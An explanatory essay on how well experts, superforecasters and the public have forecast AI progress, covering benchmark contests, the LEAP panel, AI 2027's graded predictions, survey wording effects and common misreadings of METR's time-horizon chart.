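Several surprises are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one, but only if the events are unrelated, and questions about AI are usually related. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, reading and general knowledge together, so a forecaster who fails to foresee it will get all three forecasts wrong.

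### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They had to predict the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) gave the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
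| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic.

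The platform may have caused part of the error, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the limit explained his miss on MMLU, but thought the MATH result would very likely have surprised him anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool without this limit. The actual 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

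The MATH result came from a model called Minerva and was published on the day the question closed. Until then, the best score had been about 7%. If the result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people had tried MATH when the contest began, so a much wider range of forecasts would have been sensible.

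Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that simply combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

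Two good forecasts are little evidence that Steinhardt was well calibrated, but his success probably wasn't just luck. He had also written down his reasons, which included most of the improvements that later raised the MATH score, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the subjects of the questions, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

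The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened. The Brier scores below treat each probability as a yes-or-no forecast.

| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
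|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

The superforecasters averaged 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. But the table includes only events that happened, so it favours whoever gave the highest probabilities, whether or not they had good reasons. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

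The superforecasters were wrong about MATH partly because they missed recent news. In the tournament's early stage, they gave a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out around the time they were answering, and they raised their forecasts in the later stage.

The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon removal, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

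Individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

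The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes a sample of the public and a group of superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

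For many questions, panellists give a low, middle and high estimate. The "median expert" forecast is the median of their middle estimates, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's uncertainty and half from disagreement between them.

Experts' median forecasts have been too low for several AI benchmarks. In 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was a score of 75% by 2030, but at least one model had apparently passed that score by September 2026.

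The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, proved wrong even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

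A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The forecast score was too low, but the rise in ability is less certain than the jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

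In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

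The expert forecast was low compared with METR's own trends. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December required doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than even METR's long-run trend since 2019. If 80% horizons kept pace with the faster trend since 2024, the record would be about 11 hours by the end of the year. If Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week, its 80% horizon has very probably passed 3.4 hours already.

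Superforecasters may have underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster in a LEAP survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the human record on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition.

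These results come from ordinary questions about future events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that researchers still need to learn how well AI answers other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

LEAP's long-range forecasts are much harder to check. LEAP defines AGI as affordable commercial AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", but the panel's report first presented this as a 23%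 probability of rapid progress.

### Forecasts that were too high or nearly right

Some people who expected very fast progress have overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

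Among the benchmarks, *AI 2027* was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure comes from first averaging the predictions within categories, such as computing power and revenue, because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace in the scenario's original chart, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model. Progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* would still be very fast.

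A larger survey for 2025 came out about right on most benchmarks. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains, and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
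| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and many followed AI closely. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered later had already seen much of the year's rise. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct figure would have raised even a fairly high forecast to only about $19 billion.

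Good results one year don't guarantee good results the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in this survey, predicted in mid-January 2026 how far METR's 50% time horizon would rise by the end of the year. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March her forecast already looked clearly too low.

Forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", a system that passes a set list of tests, moved later between 2025 and 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters saw progress slowing, because if a date moves one year later over the course of a year, the expected wait is unchanged. Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five.

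Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. But he adds that what company leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18, and 18 months is a large error for anyone planning for the coming year.

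### Does surprise make forecasting useless?

The fact that AI progress surprised experts is weaker evidence that their forecasts were bad than it seems, and bad forecasts are a weaker reason to give up on forecasting AI than people sometimes argue.

AI progress has surprised many experts, but to different degrees and not every time. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave the eventual QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, so it should not have shocked them. Forecasts by Steinhardt and Metaculus were close to the actual results in 2023, and respondents to the 2025 survey predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly.

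Whether the surprises show that the forecasts were bad depends on how closely the events were related. If the superforecasters' four probabilities were right and the events were unrelated, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000. If one cause could have produced them all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave to the least likely event. Even that is low enough to suggest that they underestimated AI. For the experts, the same calculation gives a chance between 1 in 500 and 8.6%, which is weaker evidence that they underestimated it.

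Inaccurate forecasts can still be better than the alternatives. The tournament's public participants scored at about the level of the bottom 3% of its experts and superforecasters. People who ignore all forecasts still have expectations, often that things will stay as they are. On MATH, expecting no change would have meant predicting 7% for June 2022, which was even further from the result than the Hypermind forecast. Trend extrapolation also did better than individual participants, so the tournament is hardly evidence against every kind of forecasting.

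The case against long-range forecasts is stronger. According to Sarma and colleagues, too few AGI forecasts have resolved for researchers to check how well calibrated they are. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions also showed no relationship to people's views about long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks is no reason to trust someone's estimate for 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method underlies estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. Its authors still support quantitative forecasting in general, and one of them advises LEAP.

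### Trends, dates and jumps

Forecasters can be good at predicting an average trend but poor at predicting when a particular milestone will arrive. They can also have good reason to expect a jump without knowing when it will happen.

An average trend is often the easiest of these to forecast, especially when it depends on visible inputs such as spending on computer chips, but one bad assumption can make the forecast wrong. A retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that an older forecasting model by Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power. But the model assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between multiplying efficiency by 3.7 and multiplying it by 243. Cotra had based her estimate mainly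 on a study of progress on the AlexNet image-recognition task, where many of the easy improvements had already been made.

The date of a single milestone also depends on when someone tries to reach it and when they publish. Minerva's score would have passed 50% whether it was published in June or July 2022, but the publication date determined whether Hypermind's forecasters had been too cautious or too optimistic. The public learned of AlphaGo's first win over a professional about three months after it happened.

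Forecasts of a jump are even harder to score when its date is unknown. Suppose a benchmark has a 3% chance of a large jump each month. The chance of at least one jump is then 31% within a year and 67% within three years. A forecaster who knows this can be fairly confident that a jump is coming, but will give each month only a 3% chance. For the month when the jump arrives, the forecaster will get a Brier score of 0.94, even though every probability was correct.

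## What the public expects of AI

Few members of the public enter forecasting contests, but pollsters have asked many of them about AI's future. It is easy to read the answers as a single attitude, for or against AI. The questions actually measure several different things:

- *Expected speed* is what people think AI will be able to do, and by when.
- *Expected benefit* is whether they think its effects will be good or bad.
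- *Worry* is how much the prospect troubles them.

One person can hold any mixture of views on how fast AI will advance, how much good it will do, and how worrying it is. A translator may expect AI to do her whole job within three years, think that cheap translation will be good for the world, and still worry a lot about paying her rent. Likewise, the public can agree with experts about AI's speed but disagree about its benefits, or the reverse.

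### Later dates than the experts give

The most direct comparison of expected speed comes from LEAP, because it puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. It also asked for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. These are the median answers:

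| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year AI handles eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The forecasts for 2026 are close together, perhaps because everyone was estimating how far a record of 1.5 hours could rise in eight months. The later dates are up to nine years apart.

Together, the public's two medians imply that the horizon would take about ten years to grow from 3 hours to 8, doubling roughly every seven years. In METR's slowest trend, the one since 2019, horizons double about every six and a half months. At that pace, the 3.1 hours that METR reported on 8 May would become 8 hours early in 2027, so even the superforecasters' date looks cautious. Inferring a seven-year doubling time is a little unfair to the public, because the two medians may come from different people and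 few respondents are likely to have checked one answer against the other.

LEAP's public group is also not fully representative of Americans, because it consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research. The researchers reweight the answers to match the US population, which can correct for age or education but not for the kind of curiosity that makes someone answer long surveys about AI every month.

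The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Respondents used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The scale measures how much AI changes society, not whether the change is welcome, so the gap is more about how quickly people expect change than about how beneficial they expect it to be.

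### "Two years" and "never"

Other surveys seem to contradict each other. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a survey of a random sample of Swedish adults. Of the 4,046 people invited, 1,026 responded between June and October 2024. Only 28% thought AI would eventually produce machines that could do every kind of job as well as a person.

According to the paper's abstract, the public thinks such AI is more than 20 years away, but the paper's table of results does not support this. Only 5.4% of respondents chose "more than 20 years", while 72% said it would never happen. The most common timeframe was 6–10 years, chosen by 8.3%.

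A year earlier, Americans apparently expected something similar very soon. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted between May and July 2023 as a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two years.

Swedes and Americans may really differ, but the two surveys used such different methods that they could have produced these results from the same population.

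**What the words mean.** The Swedish question covers every job, including surgery and plumbing. Pauketat and colleagues left "AGI" undefined to capture what people understood by it. Their respondents put both human-level AI and superintelligence five years away. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for much the same thing and expect superintelligence later, so many respondents must have been using the words differently. Someone who had just discovered ChatGPT, then about six months old, might take "general intelligence" to mean a program that can talk about anything.

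Wording affects experts' forecasts too. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The researchers gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound almost equivalent.

The Swedish researchers asked a yes-or-no question with no "not sure" option, then asked those who said yes for a date. The AIMS researchers asked for a date first. Their question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now", and people could enter a number, say that the AI already existed, or say that it never would (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*).

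Asking people "how many years" nudges them towards giving a number. AIMS provides some evidence of how much this matters in its questions about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as happiness and suffering. When AIMS asked how many years away sentient AI was, 10% said never. When it asked whether AI could ever be sentient and offered "not sure" as an answer, 24% said no and 38% were not sure.

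**Who counts towards the median.** The AIMS medians leave out everyone who answered "never" and count "already exists" as zero years. Anthis and colleagues give enough detail about sentient AI to show the effect, and the Swedish results allow a similar comparison:

| Survey and event | Whose answers count | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, AI that can do all jobs | Everyone | Never |
| Sweden, AI that can do all jobs | Only people who gave a date | 11–15 years |
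| US, sentient AI | Only people who expect it in the future | 10 years |
| US, sentient AI | The same people, plus those who say it already exists | 5 years |

One in five Americans in that survey thought sentient AI already existed, and including them halved the median. In Sweden, leaving out "never" makes a public that mostly rejects the idea appear to expect it in a little over a decade, since 46% of those who gave a date chose ten years or less. A median calculated this way is *conditional* because it covers only people who expect the event, and it has to appear alongside the share who don't.

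Even after this adjustment, the Swedish median is still much longer than two years. A good part of the remaining difference is probably because AGI was left undefined and because some Americans believed it had already arrived, an answer the Swedish survey did not offer. The two-year forecast ran out in mid-2025, but it can't be scored because nobody had said what would count as AGI.

Newer survey waves have not established whether Americans still expect AGI so soon. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on another 1,099 adults surveyed in November and December 2024. It repeats that the public expects sentient AI, AGI and superintelligence within two to five years, but the AGI figure comes from the 2023 supplement. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave and a new supplement in 2025 but gives no expected dates.

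### Hope and worry are separate questions

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts from August to October 2024. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public.

People can be gloomy about AI without doubting that it will become more capable. In the same survey, 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called this unlikely. On other questions, the experts expected more change. 62% of them thought AI would lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. For cashiers, 73% of both groups expected fewer jobs. These answers do not measure precisely how fast either group expects AI to advance.

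In spring 2026, 42% of LEAP's public group expected AI to have a positive impact over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults from June and July 2026, found that 18% expected a positive impact and 39% a negative one, so LEAP's higher figure probably doesn't mean that Americans had warmed to AI. Annenberg asked about ten years instead of 20, but that is unlikely to explain its 24-point gap with LEAP. The difference more likely comes from who answered each survey.

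Even people who study AI don't necessarily expect fast progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups of forecasters expected the world's average life satisfaction to stay nearly flat until 2040, no matter how fast AI advanced.

People can expect AI to bring benefits and still worry about it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while anxiety also increased. In Sweden, Fors Connolly and colleagues identified a group of about 42% of respondents who mostly expected both great medical advances and mass unemployment.

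People may also expect harm without feeling personally at risk. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years. In its spring survey, 29% were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours, which is about 41% of those who were working.

The phrasing of a question can also inflate worry. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 71% of people with an opinion agreed with a statement supporting government regulation to slow AI development, but 37% agreed with one opposing it. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both. Anthis and colleagues had included the reversed statement to check for this tendency to say yes. Support still clearly outweighed opposition, but the 71% figure alone overstates how settled people's views were.

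### What using a chatbot can tell someone

People who use AI more are more hopeful about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its summer respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month:

| Use in the past month | Positive impact on the US | Negative impact on the US | Negative effect on jobs | Negative effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
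| Once, twice or a few times | 14% | 40% | 59% | 69% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 29% | 57% | 69% |

Heavy AI users are three times as likely as non-users to expect a positive impact overall, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. People more familiar with AI seem to see more benefits without dismissing the risks.

Using AI may not cause the optimism, since people who already like the idea may use it more. Younger adults were also less optimistic than older ones, even though more of them used AI. Only 15% of adults under 30 had not used it in the past month, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Among adults under 30, 11% expected a positive impact and 47% a negative one, compared with 21% and 30% of the older group. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both spring and summer, so researchers could test whether those who started using AI in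 between became more hopeful, but the published results give only overall changes.

These figures concern AI's benefits, and there is less evidence on how quickly people expect it to advance. Among Swedes who thought AI would one day do all jobs, those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly did not expect this any sooner than the others did. They expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later.

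Pauketat and colleagues compared their representative sample with people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. The Prolific group was less likely to think sentient AI already existed (11% against 17%) but more likely to think it was possible (41% against 35%). If experience has the same effect on beliefs about AGI, people who have hardly used AI may be making the median predicted date for AGI earlier. But the groups also differed in education and politics, and in the 2023 survey younger adults were more likely than older ones to think sentient AI already existed.

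People who use a chatbot learn how well one product handles the tasks they give it now. They learn little about how fast AI is improving, because measuring a pace takes at least two observations. The product may also not be a frontier model. Everyday requests can saturate, as benchmarks do. A chatbot that already writes good emails can't write much better ones, so someone who asks only for emails may see no progress in a year when scores in research mathematics rise sharply. Someone impressed by one brilliant answer may also assume an ability that the chatbot fails to show on the next question.

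A more informative approach is to save tasks from one's own work that current models fail and try them again on each new model. As with any small benchmark, scores on this private one can differ by chance. If two equally good models each have a 45% chance of solving any given task, the second will solve at least three more tasks out of ten than the first about one time in eight.

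## How non-experts read charts and dated forecasts

People can learn what a chatbot can do for them now by trying it, but to judge where AI is heading, most depend on other people's charts and predictions. They may never see a chart, or they may misread it, understand it but doubt it, or believe it and do nothing differently. Each of these problems needs separate evidence, because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a clearer chart won't persuade a reader who understood the original but distrusts its makers.

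### What reaches people

The best-known picture of AI progress is METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of tasks that leading models complete with 50% success, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that no other AI data has captured the public's attention in the same way. But the article describes only AI researchers, investors and industry watchers studying the chart, so it is weak evidence about what most voters have seen.

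Many people probably get a sentence about METR's chart rather than see it. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) told the radio station's audience that, according to METR, "AI is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found a doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete, most of them in software. The journalist Derek Thompson argues in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026) that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme.

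Some of the precision disappears before journalists get involved. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Gary Marcus complains that social media posts about METR's paper made claims about tasks in general, which the paper did not. Witkin partly blames METR, whose summary begins by describing "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and mentions software only in the forecast.

Readers forget the qualifications on dated forecasts in the same way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI board member, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine adds that this view is an outlier, and that even most people who worry about such risks think they are a few years away. A reader who remembers only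 "six months" mistakes a possible disaster for one predicted by that date.

### Underestimating compound growth

A quantity has the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Without calculating, what would you guess it will be five years after the last one?

The answer is about 22,000, because each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Someone who keeps adding the last yearly increase of 93 gets 613.

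Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people series like this one in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience of growing quantities. Psychologists use the term *exponential growth bias* for this tendency to underestimate compounding.

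In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported that the more people underestimated compound interest, the more they tended to borrow and the less they tended to save. For *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Lorenzo Ciccione and colleagues asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. Those who knew more mathematics made smaller errors.

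The same arithmetic applies to AI, though none of these experiments was about it. If a one-hour time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours after one year and 512 hours after three. Someone who sees the first year's gain of 7 hours and expects the same gain each year will predict only 22 hours after three years.

The bias may help explain why the public's forecasts in the LEAP survey implied that horizons would double only about every seven years. But the forecasts are not proof of the bias, because a person can understand compounding and still expect AI progress to slow down. Testing for the bias would require telling people that the doubling continues and then asking them for the result.

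### Logarithmic charts in the pandemic

A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people extend well. Ciccione and colleagues found that using one reduced people's underestimation of exponential growth. But experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic showed that people often misread logarithmic charts in other ways.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 people in the United States a chart of the same COVID-19 deaths with either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those with the ordinary chart answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions of the number of deaths a week later.

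These results conflict less than they seem to. Readers can easily extend a line on a logarithmic chart but have trouble comparing amounts. A reader of METR's chart, which usually has a logarithmic axis, can see that the pace has been fairly steady but miss that the latest doubling added more hours than all the earlier ones combined.

Misreading a chart also doesn't necessarily change what people want done. In a Canadian experiment, Semra Sevi and colleagues found that showing COVID-19 cases on a logarithmic rather than a linear scale did not affect citizens' support for confinement (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, 2020).

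There seems to be no comparable experiment on charts of AI progress. The nearest evidence is about how well people know what a model can do. Ho (2025) cites an online challenge in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* in which people estimated the probability that GPT-4 would succeed at various tasks. The median participant apparently did worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

### Common misreadings of METR's chart

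In a February 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, Grace Huckins called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI, and a METR researcher told her that people were reading too much into it. METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's website and a note by one of the study's main authors correct many of the same mistakes.

The hours on a time-horizon chart measure how long tasks take humans, but one misreading treats them as how long the model can work. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, for example, presents the horizon as how long an AI can "keep working before it starts making mistakes". The hours also don't add up across separate tasks. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would not count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand copies of the model could do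 one each.

A second mistake is to expect success at that length. The headline figure is the length at which a model fails half the time, and the length it can handle falls steeply as the required success rate rises. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the simplest version of METR's curve (β = 1) gives:

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
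| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrations. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, but its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the whole suite at about 230 tasks. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the measurement, because if they kept a model from ever scoring above 98%, its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

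How much the failures matter depends on who checks the work. The discussion at Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the point that a 50% success rate can be transformative for a researcher who reviews every result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous for a company that sends results straight to customers. Ho notes that METR's human testers also failed about half of the hour-long tasks they tried, though often because they lacked the right expertise or gave up.

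It is also wrong to read the chart as covering all jobs, because time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. The METR note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Ho cites a rough calculation that would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days for chess, but this didn't mean they could do a day's office work.

Even within software, METR's tasks require little background knowledge. An eight-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in eight hours. Ho gives email as an example of work that requires more background knowledge. A model can write a good email in seconds, but it may lack information about what the sender and recipient agreed last week.

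According to OpenAI's records of its own research, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, its agents completed 46% of such tasks without help in October 2026. METR's curve with β = 1 implies a much higher success rate, 93% on a three-hour task, if GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff may have used other models too and the two organisations estimate task lengths differently. The success rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

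Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long for work inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. He calculates that forecasts derived from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times too high, respectively. Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Witkin points out that METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its paid testers on problems from METR's own code. That difference could explain much of the gap Naam found, but probably not all of it.

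The line on the chart does not give a date for general AI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) lists conclusions that readers have drawn from it, including that AGI is close, that the apocalypse is near and that AI could replace whole departments. The chart measures none of these. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* similarly objects to reading the original paper as implying that AGI will arrive soon.

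Extending the line gives a date when models might complete software tasks that take a person a month. Getting from there to AGI requires further assumptions about reliability and other kinds of work. It is also unclear what the measure means for tasks that long. None of METR's tasks in March 2026 was longer than 30 hours, and none involved working with a person. According to the METR note, the tasks don't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or could do the whole job alone. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* use time horizons to predict dates, but those dates depend on what forecasters add to the chart.

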